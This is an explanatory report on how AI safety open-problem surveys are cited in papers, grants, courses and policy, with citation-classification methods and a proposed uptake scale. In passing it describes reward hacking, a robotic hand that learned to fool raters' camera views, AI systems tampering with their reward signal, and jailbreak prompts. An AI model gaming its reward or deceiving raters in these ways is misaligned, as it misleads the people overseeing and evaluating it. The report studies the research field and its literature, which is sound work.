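# How AI safety open-problem surveys are cited and used in papers, grants, courses and policy

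## What are open-problem surveys, and who might use them?

An open-problem survey in AI safety (a problem survey, for short) is a paper by several authors that mainly lists unsolved research problems. AI safety is the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing harm, whether through accident, misuse or goals their designers didn't intend. Since 2021, groups of 4 to 44 researchers have published such surveys, some on machine-learning safety as a whole and some on a single technique or subfield. Others cite them in research papers, funders' calls for proposals (public invitations to apply for grants), course readings and government reports.

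A survey's citation count doesn't show how people used the survey. One author may have picked a problem from it and spent two years on that problem. Another may have needed a reference for the remark that AI safety is unsolved, and could have cited any of a dozen papers. Each adds one to the count. The two-year project is an example of *uptake*, which means work, money or teaching that goes to a specific problem in a survey and can be traced back to that survey.

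### Surveys, reviews and agendas

Unlike a literature review, which covers what researchers have already done, a problem survey covers what they haven't. Both kinds of paper exist for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training AI systems, particularly large language models (LLMs), towards goals too vague to write down as a formula. People rate or compare the model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to imitate their ratings. The developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reviews methods for doing this and raises open questions in its closing discussion. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) devotes the whole middle of the paper to the ways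 the method goes wrong.

That survey came out in July 2023 with 32 authors. It labels 13 of its 23 challenges "tractable" and the other 10 "fundamental". Better RLHF could deal with the tractable ones, but overcoming a fundamental one would require a method that is no longer RLHF. (The authors admit that the line is soft.) One tractable challenge is that raters can't see everything. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues recount, people trained a robotic hand to grasp an object while watching flat images of a 3D scene. The hand learned to move between the raters' viewpoint and the object instead of towards the object, because the raters could not tell the difference in a flat image.

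One of the fundamental problems is that a reward model trained on comparisons can learn to prefer outputs that raters score lower on average. Suppose a rater always recognises outputs of type A as worth 1. The same rater scores outputs of type B as 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks their value and scores them 0 in the other 60%. On average B scores 4 and A scores 1. But if the rater only says which of two outputs is better, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the reward model learns to prefer A. Richer kinds of feedback would avoid this, but would require more effort from every rater.

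Several of the 23 challenges fall under *scalable oversight*, the ability to supervise a model well with limited time and resources, even when its work is too hard for the supervisor to judge. The survey includes a finding that people who checked a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Casper and colleagues wanted to give industry practitioners common knowledge of such flaws and researchers open questions. They also listed training details that companies could disclose to auditors, and urged both policymakers and researchers to invest in the work.

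A problem survey also differs from a laboratory's research agenda, which sets out what one group plans to do and usually argues for that group's favourite approach. An example is the 2018 agenda on reward modelling by Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind. A problem survey mostly lists problems for other people to work on. Its contributors tend to come from many institutions, and they don't commit to working on the problems they list.

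### From five problems to two hundred questions

The forerunner of these surveys is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues. They wanted to point out a few problems "ready for experimentation today" and to review the existing literature on them, so the paper was partly a literature review as well. There were five problems, which *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) sets out one by one:

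- negative side effects, such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase;
- reward hacking, where a system scores well on its stated goal without doing what the goal was for;
- scalable oversight;
- safe exploration, which means trying out new actions without causing damage;
- robustness to distributional change, which means coping with conditions unlike the training data.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, September 2021) offered "a revised and expanded collection of concrete problems". Two of its four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also worked on the 2016 paper. The 2021 paper named four broad problems. *Robustness* is the ability to withstand attackers and rare events, such as a stop sign on someone's shirt. *Monitoring* means detecting misuse and discovering unexpected capabilities early. *Alignment*, as the paper uses the term, means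 building models that represent and safely pursue human values, which are hard to specify. *Systemic safety* covers a model's surroundings, such as the security of the computers it runs on. The paper was written mainly for technical readers and offered research directions they could start or continue within a few years.

The survey's appendix splits the four areas into twelve problems and scores each for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Adversarial robustness (the part of robustness that concerns deliberate attacks) got the lowest mark for neglectedness, reserved for the ten most researched topics at leading conferences. Many researchers were already working on it before the survey listed it, so later work on attacks may not be a result of the survey.

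The lists had grown by April 2024, when *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) set out 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions. The paper has 42 authors and about a hundred pages of main text. It defines *alignment* more narrowly than Hendrycks and colleagues do: a system is aligned when it is "trying" to behave as some human actor intends, and for simplicity the paper takes that actor to be the developer. An aligned system can still fail through incompetence, or do harm because its developer wanted it to. Two people who cite these surveys for "alignment" may therefore mean different things by the word.

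One of the 18 challenges, for example, concerns in-context learning, an LLM's ability to pick up a task from its prompt alone. Anwar and colleagues ask which behaviours a suitable prompt can bring out of a fixed model. If the right prompt can bring out every behaviour, nobody can fully prevent jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Existing proofs suggest this is the case for some hand-built models, but nobody knows whether the proofs apply to models trained in the ordinary way. Anwar and colleagues wrote mainly for junior researchers and newcomers, and intended each question to be roughly the size of a dissertation. They don't try to survey any one area comprehensively, but they do claim to give the most comprehensive treatment of the challenges to date.

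*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, July 2024) covers the technical work that governance needs. Its 33 authors arranged 38 problem areas in a grid. One axis lists what a regulator or auditor might want to be able to do, such as verify a claim or gain access to a model. The other lists what they might do it to: data, computing hardware, models, or systems in use. Each area comes with numbered example questions. Question 25, for instance, is how to evaluate the capabilities and risks of whole networks of interacting AI agents (systems that act with some independence). According to the abstract, the paper is for technical researchers and research funders. It includes a reading guide that lists different parts for cryptographers and hardware engineers, and it ends with a two-page policy brief. The paper excludes work that directly makes AI systems safer,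 so it is an odd source to cite for the claim that alignment is unsolved.

*Interpretability* is the study of why a model produces the outputs it does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., January 2025) covers the branch that studies the computations inside a neural network. Its 29 authors define understanding a network as knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal with it. Networks are hard to break into meaningful parts, partly because a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The authors sort the open problems into methods, applications and social questions. They cite nine recent reviews and justify writing another by saying that theirs focuses on the future directions the field might benefit most from prioritising.

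Of the six surveys, this one comes closest to being a single organisation's document. Apollo Research, a safety research organisation, wrote the synthesis on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. According to a note on the first page, the views don't necessarily reflect those of any individual author. Reuel and colleagues include a similar warning in their paper, which applies to everyone except the two lead authors. Because of such warnings, a long author list is weaker evidence of agreement than it might seem.

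*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, February 2025) is the last of these surveys and has the most authors, 44. Lewis Hammond, the lead author, works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, a grant-making charity. The paper covers harm that arises between AI systems rather than inside one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that collected the judgements of 272 experts, defines the problem this way: agents' incentives can lead them into conflict or collusion, and the structure of a system with many agents can produce cascading failures and new security holes. One comment in the study, however, describes multi-agent systems as more a catalyst of other risks than a risk of their own.

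### Overlap between the lists

The same problem often appears on several lists. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* includes scalable oversight, and the surveys by Casper and colleagues and Anwar and colleagues both have sections on it. The 2025 survey by Hammond and colleagues is entirely about the risks of interacting agents, which are also one of the 18 challenges in the 2024 survey by Anwar and colleagues and one of the 38 governance areas. If a new paper on collusion between agents cites none of these three, readers can't tell from its topic alone which of them, if any, its authors had read.

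Some people also wrote more than one of the surveys. Stephen Casper co-wrote four of the six, and Lewis Hammond and Alan Chan co-wrote three each. Seven of the 32 people who wrote the RLHF survey also worked on the LLM survey, which has 42 authors. *Author overlap* means that people who wrote a survey also write, advise on or fund the document that uses it. This is not improper in a small field, but it makes a citation from one survey to another poor evidence that the cited survey persuaded anyone unconnected to its authors.

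### Four channels of use

Research papers provide more citations to inspect than any other channel. A paper takes up a survey when it names one of the listed questions and tries to answer it. For instance, Anwar and colleagues suggest using interpretability tools to find out why LLMs sometimes do worse when their prompt contains examples from the test distribution itself. A paper that quoted this suggestion and ran the experiment would almost certainly count as uptake.

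Many citations make only loose use of the survey they cite. Casper and colleagues cite Hendrycks and colleagues for the comparison of safety measures to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes should not line up. Sharkey and colleagues cite the survey by Anwar and colleagues in a string of nine reviews. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a long report from 2024, falls somewhere in between. It summarizes both the 2016 and the 2021 lists and links the newer categories to its own chapters. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) engages more closely, matching three of the original problem definitions with real-world cases and looking for what each definition leaves out. Readers have to check the sentences around a reference to tell whether it is problem-specific or a ritual citation that any similar reference could replace.

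Grants are the second channel, and the evidence for it is in calls for proposals and lists of funded projects. A funder that used the governance survey might invite proposals on how to verify the location of an AI chip, one of the survey's 38 areas, and credit Reuel and colleagues for the idea. Without that credit, a matching topic is weak evidence that the funder used the survey, since funders and survey authors read the same earlier work and often talk to one another. Funders can also influence surveys. Schmidt Sciences commissioned the interpretability survey, so in that case the funder's interest came before the list.

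A syllabus can show whether a course uses a survey, both at universities and in training programmes for people entering the field. A title listed under "further reading" shows only that the teacher knew of the paper. A clearer sign of use would be a week on reward models in which students read the relevant part of the RLHF survey and then reproduce one of the failures it describes, perhaps the case above in which comparisons favour the worse output. Of the six groups, Anwar and colleagues address this audience most explicitly, calling their work an "ideal educational resource for newcomers to the field".

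Government reports make up the fourth channel, together with international documents such as the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities. Officials rarely run experiments, so uptake here has to be a recommendation, a budget line or a rule change. A good candidate is watermarking, which hides a signal in AI-generated content that people can't notice but a detector can. Several governments have shown interest in it, but Reuel and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether current methods can do what those governments want. Citing them only to say that AI governance faces technical challenges would not count as uptake, but a report would count if it cited them on that gap and then recommended money for closing it, or delayed a labelling requirement until someone had.

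## How can a ritual citation be told from a sign of real use?

Since the 1970s, sociologists and information scientists have been classifying the passages in which papers cite other work, mostly to find out what citation counts measure. Their schemes weren't designed for problem surveys and fit them poorly in places, but the studies give base rates for how often a reference of any kind matters to the paper that cites it.

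### Debts and persuasion

*What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (Tahamtan and Bornmann, 2019) traces the older of two accounts of citation to the sociologist Robert Merton, who held that scientists cite their peers mainly to credit them for ideas they have used. The sociologist Nigel Gilbert put forward the other account in 1977. He argued that authors cite respected work to help persuade readers and reviewers to accept their claims.

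The same reference means different things under these accounts. Suppose a paper on adversarial attacks opens by citing Hendrycks and colleagues. If the citation acknowledges an intellectual debt, the authors learned something from the survey. If it is meant to persuade, they needed a reviewer to agree that robustness is an open problem, and citing the survey would help persuade the reviewer whether or not they had read it.

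Ritual citation and real use both clearly happen. Bao and Teplitskiy (2023), in *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?*, call them *rhetorical* and *substantive* citation, and point to surveys in which authors admit to citing papers that they hadn't read carefully or that hadn't influenced them. They also mention a sample of psychology citations in which 9.5% flatly misdescribed the cited paper. Fear of criticism should keep authors honest, and Tahamtan and Bornmann describe a theory along these lines. But that fear can't have much effect on citations for general remarks, because nobody will object that Anwar and colleagues fail to support the statement that LLM safety faces many challenges.

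A rhetorical citation isn't always a ritual one. An author who settled on reward hacking years ago may cite a survey, and name the exact problem, to convince a reviewer that the topic matters. That citation is problem-specific, and no other reference could replace it without loss, but the survey had no part in the choice of topic. The wording of a passage shows how the author uses a reference, but it is much weaker evidence of whether and how the reference influenced the author.

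In 1978, the information scientist Henry Small argued that a work cited by many authors becomes a symbol for one concept, and that citing it is rather like using a technical term. Some works stand for several concepts. Tahamtan and Bornmann report a study of 578 passages that cite a book by the organisation theorist Karl Weick, in which the most frequent concept, "enactment", accounted for only 16.6%.

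A problem survey could become a symbol of one of its problems, or just of the general idea that safety is unsolved. A reader can find out which by collecting many passages that cite the survey and comparing what they cite it for. If a survey contains 200 questions and everyone cites it for the same half-sentence, it has probably become a symbol of the general idea.

### Sorting the passages

Michael Moravcsik and Poovanalingam Murugesan published one of the first schemes in 1975. As Petrovich (2018), in *Accumulation of Knowledge in Para-Scientific Areas*, recounts, they took 30 articles in theoretical high-energy physics and put five questions to each citation:

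- Does the citing paper take an idea from the reference, or a tool?
- Does it need the reference, or is the mention perfunctory?
- Does it build on the cited work, or offer an alternative to it?
- Does it agree with the cited work, or dispute it?
- Is the reference valuable, or redundant?

They judged 41% of the citations perfunctory and concluded that this cast "serious doubts" on citations as an indication of quality. A citation that is both perfunctory and redundant is close to what this report calls a ritual citation.

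Daryl Chubin and Soumyo Moitra responded in the same year with a single set of six categories, so that each citation got exactly one label. *Scaling In, Not Up?* (Simons, 2026) lists them. An *essential* citation is basic if the paper rests on the cited findings, or subsidiary if it only borrows something like a method. A *supplementary* citation gives additional information or is perfunctory. A *negational* citation disputes the cited work in part or in full. Chubin and Moitra applied the scheme to letters and articles in major physics journals. According to Petrovich, they found that most citations were affirmative and only a small fraction were negational, and later studies also found that scientists tend to avoid negative citations.

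Forty years later, *Identifying Meaningful Citations* (Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni, 2015) used a scale with four levels. At level 0 the citing paper lists the earlier work as related, at level 1 it compares its own work with it, at level 2 it uses the earlier method, and at level 3 it extends that method. The first two levels count as incidental and the last two as important. An expert labelled 465 citations in computational linguistics papers and judged 14.6% of them important. A second expert labelled a subset, and the two agreed on 93.9% of those citations when choosing between incidental and important, but on 83.6% when choosing among the four levels.

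*Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field* (Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) gives each citation two labels. The first is *essential* if the citation is needed to understand the paper's contribution, or *positioning* if it places the paper in a wider context. The second is one of seven functions: background, motivation, use, extension, continuation of the authors' own work, comparison or contrast, and future work. The team labelled 1,969 citations, again from computational linguistics. More than half (1,021) were background, and about 26% of the whole set were essential. The 26% isn't a reliable estimate for ordinary papers, because the team deliberately sought out sentences with rare functions to get enough examples.

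Authors also report that few of the references in their own papers influenced them. The computer scientist Lemire (2013) described a project in which volunteers marked the references that had really influenced their own work. They marked about 3 per paper, across 100 papers that averaged 30 references each. Lemire (2017) quoted a review by David Pride and Petr Knoth, in which the studies that used human judges found that 10.3%, 14.3% and 17.9% of citations were influential.

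So a tenth to a fifth is a reasonable expectation for a reference picked at random, at least in the fields these studies cover. The figure depends on how citations are classified. In one study that Tahamtan and Bornmann review, of 345 citing passages in engineering journals, more than half fell under "extend" and another 30% under "criticize". The other categories were "compare" and "improve", and the four shares add up to roughly the whole sample, so there seems to have been no category for a passing mention.

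A bigger difficulty for problem surveys is that most of these schemes treat a citation as important when the citing paper uses or extends something, usually a method or a dataset, while a problem survey mostly offers questions. A paper that takes its research question from Casper and colleagues will probably say so in the introduction, as the motivation for the experiment, and Jurgens and colleagues found that 93% of motivation citations were positioning. The same sentence might score 0 on the four-level scale. The base rates are therefore a rough guide for surveys, and a scheme that detects borrowed methods well could miss most of a survey's uptake.

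### Automatic labels

Valenzuela and colleagues also trained a classifier to apply their labels, using a dozen kinds of evidence about each pair of papers. These included how many times the citing paper mentions the cited one and in which sections, phrases such as "we follow" or "we used", any appearance in a table or caption, and any shared authors. The evidence also included mentions without a formal reference, such as "the Stanford parser".

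Valenzuela and colleagues set the classifier for their search engine to find 90% of important citations (its *recall*) because they didn't want users to miss anything important. At that setting, 65% of the citations it flagged were important (its *precision*). Their sample had about 68 important citations, so this corresponds to finding 61 of them along with some 33 incidental ones.

Valenzuela and colleagues also tested each kind of evidence alone, holding recall at 90%. Counting mentions by section worked best, with a precision of 37%. Checking for a shared author gave 22%, and comparing the two abstracts for similarity gave 14%, about the same as flagging every citation. They took the last result to suggest that researchers on similar topics don't necessarily influence one another. It also supports the previous section's caution against inferring from a paper's topic that its authors had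 read a given survey.

Semantic Scholar, the Allen Institute for AI's search engine for research papers, marks some citations as "highly influential". According to its *Our Product* page, a machine-learning model assigns the label by analysing the number of citations to a publication and the context around each. According to the help page *What are Highly Influential Citations?*, which cites a paper by Valenzuela and colleagues for the approach, the label depends on access to the citing paper's full text, so some influential citations go unmarked. In *Semantic Scholar*, a recorded talk about the product, the speaker says the label means that the citing paper builds on the cited one. The talk also shows a filter for citations in the methods section, for users who want to skip casual mentions in the background.

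The label is useful for a first look at who cites a survey, but it probably errs in two directions. It may miss a paper that took its question from a survey but mentioned the survey only once, in the introduction. If the current model still uses shared authors as evidence, as the 2015 one did, it will also tend to favour papers by the survey's own authors. A shared author is a fair hint in computational linguistics that one paper extends another, but it may mean very little for a survey by 42 people in a small field. A study of outside influence also has to set aside papers that share authors with the survey.

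Later classifiers also make many mistakes. Jurgens and colleagues' classifier for essential citations had a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.56, so it missed nearly half of the essential citations. The version published in 2018 (Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues, *Measuring the Evolution of a Scientific Field through Citation Frames*) drops the distinction between essential and positioning citations and keeps six functions. It averaged 0.53 across the six, on a 0-to-1 measure that combines precision and recall. Always guessing the most common function would score 0.09.

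A human reader in a hurry would also make one of the errors from the 2016 paper. The citing sentence describes ImageNet, a large image database, as widely used, so the citation looks like pure background. But the sentence before it shows that the citing paper's own dataset was built from ImageNet. Search engines often display only a single citing sentence, and anyone who judges a citation from that alone will get cases like this wrong.

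Timing is also evidence, and checking it requires no judgement about wording. References that shaped a study tend to be there from the first draft. *Predicting substantive biomedical citations without full text* reports survey data in which authors rated a reference's influence 50% higher if they had added it early rather than during peer review. Many AI papers stay online in several versions, so a reader can often check whether the first one cited an open-problem survey. A citation added later suggests that a reviewer asked for it or that the authors were tidying up, but its presence in the first version is weaker evidence of real use, since authors put ritual citations into first drafts too.

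### What GPT-5 made of one footnote

LLMs can draw on the whole paper and some knowledge of the field when classifying a citation, but that may not be enough to solve the problem. Simons tested GPT-5 on a single hard case, a footnote in Chubin and Moitra's 1975 paper. The footnote credits Derek de Solla Price with introducing a distinction between references and citations, and adds that Gilbert and a co-author then "reiterated" it. This looks routine, but Gilbert suggested in 1977 that it could be read as a veiled rebuke to him and his co-author for using the distinction without crediting Price. He argued more broadly that competent readers can disagree about the purpose of a reference, so no classification scheme will make them all agree.

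In the first stage of the test, GPT-5 received only the footnote and had to pick one of Chubin and Moitra's six categories. It chose "supplementary" in all 30 runs, but within that category it chose "perfunctory" 19 times and "additional information" 11 times. The human experts in the 2015 study also agreed more on the broad category than on the narrower one.

In the second stage, the model got the full text of the citing paper and both cited works, and had to propose five different readings per run. Simons used six versions of the prompt. Three led the model through intermediate steps, such as checking its expectations against the cited texts, and three asked for the readings directly. In each group, one prompt had no examples and the other two had different paragraphs of examples. Simons coded the 450 readings from 90 runs for 21 recurring ideas.

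The prompts changed how often an idea came up, typically by 3 to 9 percentage points. The intermediate steps, for instance, cut by about 9 points the share of readings that treated the footnote as a licence to use the terms flexibly. All eight readings that treated it as a pointer for students or other newcomers came from runs whose prompt had given that as an example. None of the 450 readings arrived at Gilbert's rebuke, although they usually mentioned the missing credit to Price. Simons suspects that training for agreeable behaviour makes the model less likely to identify conflict. The model's output also contained factual errors, such as the statement that Chubin and Moitra cited Price alongside certain authors, which they never did.

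The test used one model and one footnote, which Simons chose for its difficulty, so it gives no error rate for ordinary passages. It does show that even 30 identical answers need checking. Anyone who uses an LLM to sort the passages that cite a survey should publish the prompt and rerun the job with differently worded examples. I expect such a model to be worst at spotting polite disagreement with a survey.

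### Do ritual citations do any good?

It's tempting to treat ritual citations as noise, but Bao and Teplitskiy argue that a literature without rhetorical citing might be worse off. Since no research community does without it, they simulated one. Their artificial literature has 600 papers of varying quality, and 1,000 authors arrive one after another. Each author goes through the same steps:

1. The author ranks the papers by apparent quality, which is true quality plus fit with the author's topic, a random error, and 0.001 for every citation the paper already has.
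2. The author reads the top 120 and learns their true quality.
3. The author cites those that exceed a personal threshold. These are the substantive citations.
4. If the list has fewer than 40 references, the author fills it with the papers of highest rhetorical value. That value is partly a random draw for each author and paper, and partly depends on apparent quality.

Bao and Teplitskiy then switched off the last step and compared the results. With rhetorical citing, the turnover in cited papers from one author to the next was more than twice as high, and inequality in citations was about 31% lower. The correlation between citation counts and quality was also slightly higher, by 0.026, but this gain nearly vanished when the simulated authors differed more in what suited their topics, or when existing citations counted for twice as much. The journal version, *A simulation-based analysis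 of the impact of rhetorical citations in science* (Bao and Teplitskiy, 2024), recast the hypotheses as open questions and kept all three findings.

They don't endorse rhetorical citing, and their model leaves out harms such as the spread of misinformation. The simulated authors also don't change what they write to suit the way others cite. The result may not carry over to problem surveys. In the main model, each author finds different papers rhetorically useful, which spreads citations across papers. But a survey that supports "safety is unsolved" is useful to everyone in the field for the same purpose, so ritual citing might instead concentrate citations on a few well-known surveys.

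A simpler defence is that these references help readers. Bart Penders, in *Ten simple rules for responsible referencing*, points out that authors use citations to show which school of thought they belong to, and that a long string of them can signal a well-studied subject. A newcomer who follows a passing reference to Anwar and colleagues also gets a list of 200 questions, and may pick one to work on. The reference would then have done some good, but it would still be a ritual citation and no evidence that its own author worked on anything in the survey.

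### A five-step scale

The rest of this text places each use of a survey on a five-step scale. Valenzuela and colleagues earlier graded references on four levels, and *All Fingers are not Equal* (Chakraborty and Narayanam, 2016) labelled them by intensity. Those older scales mostly measure reliance on a method, while this one measures how closely a document engages with a listed problem. The examples are invented.

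1. *General mention.* A paper cites Anwar and colleagues for the remark that the safety of LLMs is an open problem. Another survey would do as well, so this is a ritual citation.
2. *Use of the survey's categories.* A paper sorts earlier work into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, and credits Hendrycks and colleagues for the division. The survey has shaped the presentation, but the paper singles out no problem from it.
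3. *Problem-specific citation.* A paper proposes a new way to collect ratings, and notes that it might help with a problem Casper and colleagues list, that raters can't see everything.
4. *A study designed around the problem.* A paper quotes the question from Reuel and colleagues about evaluating networks of AI agents, and builds a test to answer it.
5. *A result reported against the problem.* The same paper returns to the question at the end and states how much of it the test answered. A failure counts too, if the authors report it as an answer to the listed question.

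In research papers, uptake starts at step 4. A step 3 citation shows that the authors know the problem is on the list, but they may have added the citation after finishing the work. A funder reaches step 4 by funding work on the listed problem, a course by building a session or exercise around it, and a government report by including a recommendation or budget line for it. Step 5 is the result, such as a grantee's findings or a changed rule.

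A document gets the highest step reached by any of its passages that cite the survey, so the reader has to check every such passage and the sentences around it. Disagreement doesn't lower the step, because a paper that names a listed problem and argues that it is misconceived has engaged with the survey more than a paper that praises it in passing. The reader records author overlap separately, and it doesn't change the step.

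Readers will sometimes disagree by a step, as the experts in the 2015 study did, so for small samples it's safer to ask only whether a passage reaches step 3. The scale also can't measure influence that leaves no citation. Petrovich mentions what Merton called *obliteration by incorporation*, where a piece of knowledge becomes so familiar that people stop citing its source. This could happen to a survey's categories.

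### Two invented counts

A sample of 12 citing papers is too small to show that hardly anyone uses a survey's problems. Suppose that several hundred papers cite a survey, and someone draws 12 at random, reads one citing passage from each, and finds no problem-specific citations. If the true share of such citations is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹². This falls to 2.5%, the usual cut-off for one end of a 95% interval, only when *p* reaches about 26%. The sample is therefore compatible with any share from zero to about a quarter.

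If 15% of the passages were problem-specific, a sample of 12 would still contain none about one time in seven. To bring the upper limit down to 5%, the reader would need 72 passages with no problem-specific ones among them. These figures assume random sampling. The first 12 results in a search engine are not a random sample, because the engine may have sorted them by citation count or estimated influence.

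For the second example, suppose a classifier goes through 200 passages and flags 30 as problem-specific. In earlier checks its precision was 0.6 and its recall was 0.7, so about 18 of the 30 flags are right (30 × 0.6). Those 18 are 70% of all the problem-specific passages, so the total is about 26 (18 ÷ 0.7). The raw count of 30 is close to this total only because the 12 false alarms and the 8 missed passages partly cancel out.

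The correction doesn't work for a survey with a different share of problem-specific citations. In the example, the classifier wrongly flagged 12 of about 174 other passages, or 7%. If a second survey also had 200 citing passages but only 5 were problem-specific, the classifier would find 3 or 4 of them and, at the same error rate, wrongly flag about 13 others. The old correction would turn those 17 or so flags into an estimate of about 15, three times the true number. Because precision depends on how common problem-specific citations are, it has to be measured on a hand-checked sample of passages that cite the survey in question.

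## What do research papers cite the surveys for?

A survey's citation counts can differ widely between databases. Rankless' *Dan Hendrycks*, a profile page that uses data from the OpenAlex catalogue, lists 15,200 citations to 108 papers by the 2021 survey's lead author. It also lists 637 "indexed" citations to 12 papers, which include only citations from other indexed papers that have themselves been cited. This stricter rule removes about 96% of the citations.

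### Why the totals disagree

Preprints, which authors post online before or instead of peer review, account for part of the difference between databases. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) compared three databases when counting the field's papers up to 2019. Web of Science had few of them. Google Scholar had a great many, including preprints, but their quality varied and the search tools were limited, so Scopus was chosen as a compromise. Safety researchers often post their work as a preprint first, so a database that skips preprints will miss many of the papers most likely to cite a problem survey.

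Duplicate records can also distort citation counts. The RLHF survey by Casper and colleagues appeared as a preprint in July 2023 (revised that September), a 2023 article in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and a 2025 poster at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. If a database doesn't merge these records, it splits the citations between them, so each record shows too low a count. Citations per year will also be much higher if the years are counted from the 2025 poster rather than from 2023.

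Raw citation counts also favour older surveys. By October 2026, the survey by Hendrycks and colleagues had been online for five years, and those on interpretability and multi-agent risks for less than two. Dividing by age only partly corrects for this, because the number of researchers who might cite a survey has grown. Suppose 2% of new safety papers cite each of two surveys. If the field produced 1,000 papers in the older survey's first year and 3,000 in the newer one's, the older survey would get 20 citations in its first year and the newer one 60.

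The share of citations that Semantic Scholar marks as "highly influential" has the same weaknesses, since the database can only classify citations it has found. Ranking the six surveys by any of these numbers would largely reflect their ages and the database's coverage, so the citing passages are more informative.

### Field studies that count other things

The four studies described here measure the AI safety literature as a whole. They show who works on which topics and with whom, but none of them sorts citations to problem surveys by purpose.

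The most thorough reading is Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025). They searched Web of Science and Scopus for papers that combine terms for AI with "safe", "robust" or "align" and their variants. The search closed on 1 November 2023 and produced 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by *snowball sampling*, following the references to and from a few starting papers. After reading titles, abstracts and then full texts, they kept 383.

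Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers by the risk each one addresses. The largest group deals with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training examples, and the smallest with "undesirable behavior", which includes AI systems that tamper with their own reward signal. They conclude that safety research extends ordinary engineering practice and shouldn't be equated with work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Their search method probably explains part of the ranking. "Robust" is a common word in statistics, so it brings in many papers on noisy data, and the search left out most preprints and forum posts, where much of the writing on existential risk appears.

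Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh recorded each paper's Google Scholar citation count in January 2024 and used the counts to pick representative papers for each risk. They treated citations as a sign of prominence, which doesn't show why a paper was cited.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied collaboration instead. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model then judged relevant. That left 6,442 papers: 2,874 on safety alone, 2,959 on ethics alone and 609 on both. They then built a network of the researchers with at least two papers in the set, linking any two who had written together.

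In this network, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration between the communities counts against each community's figure but only once in the total. At those rates, there are about 2.8 collaborations within safety and 2.1 within ethics for every one between the two, so 4.9 out of every 5.9, or 83%, stay within one community.

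The calculation works only if everyone counted belongs to one side or the other, but 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network had a mixed record. It seems either to leave these authors out or to assign each of them to a side, so the divide may be narrower than the headline figure suggests.

A second result needs similar caution. Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 1% of authors sit on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, and they take this as a sign that contact between the fields depends on a few people. But most of that concentration isn't specific to the split between safety and ethics, because the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the two labels at random.

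Roytburg and Miller considered using citations but decided against it. Citing a review by Tahamtan and Bornmann, they argue that citation data is noisy and an imperfect signal of how readers received a work. Co-authorship is a clearer sign of active collaboration, but it can't show who reads a survey. For example, an ethics researcher may cite Hendrycks and colleagues without ever writing a paper with a safety researcher.

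To choose the safety keywords, they consulted recent surveys built around the five problems of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and "reward hacking" is one of the resulting terms. A paper that uses the list's vocabulary is therefore more likely to count as safety research than a paper on the same problem under another name. The resulting collection is not evidence that the list shaped the field, because the list influenced which papers were included.

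Juric and colleagues counted papers from 1985 to 2019 in eleven areas. They adjusted each search until about 90% of a sample of results was relevant, and they admit that they didn't read all the papers they counted. Three of the areas (reward hacking, safe exploration and distributional shift) are also on the 2016 list. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), instead looks for groups of related papers on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, and describes "AI safety" as a fuzzy catch-all. Studies like these can show that a topic grew, but linking the growth to a survey requires examining individual papers more closely.

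### Fourteen uses of three lists

Three of the field studies cite the lists themselves, so they are a convenient place to start. The table adds three works from the previous sections and a critique discussed in detail at the end of this one. The seven works use three lists 14 times, and eight of those uses are in papers from 2025. Nine of the 14 uses are of the 2016 forerunner, four are of the survey by Hendrycks and colleagues, and one is of the survey by Anwar and colleagues. The last column places each use on the five-step scale, which runs from a general mention to a reported result on a listed problem.

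| Citing work | List cited | What the reference is for | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025 | 2016 list | Earlier attempts to separate near-term from long-term problems | 1 |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025 | 2016 list | Example of a review of a well-established area | 1 |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025 | Hendrycks and colleagues | Example of a review of emerging or hypothetical issues | 1 |
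| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025 | Both of the above (two uses) | Starting points for snowball sampling | 1 |
| Roytburg and Miller, 2025 | 2016 list | Origin of the technical research agenda, with all five problems named | 2 |
| Roytburg and Miller, 2025 | 2016 list | Guide to which surveys to take keywords from | 2 |
| Sharkey and colleagues, 2025 | Anwar and colleagues | One in a string of nine reviews | 1 |
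| *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, 2024 | 2016 list and Hendrycks and colleagues (two uses) | Summary of the categories, with links to the report's own chapters | 2 |
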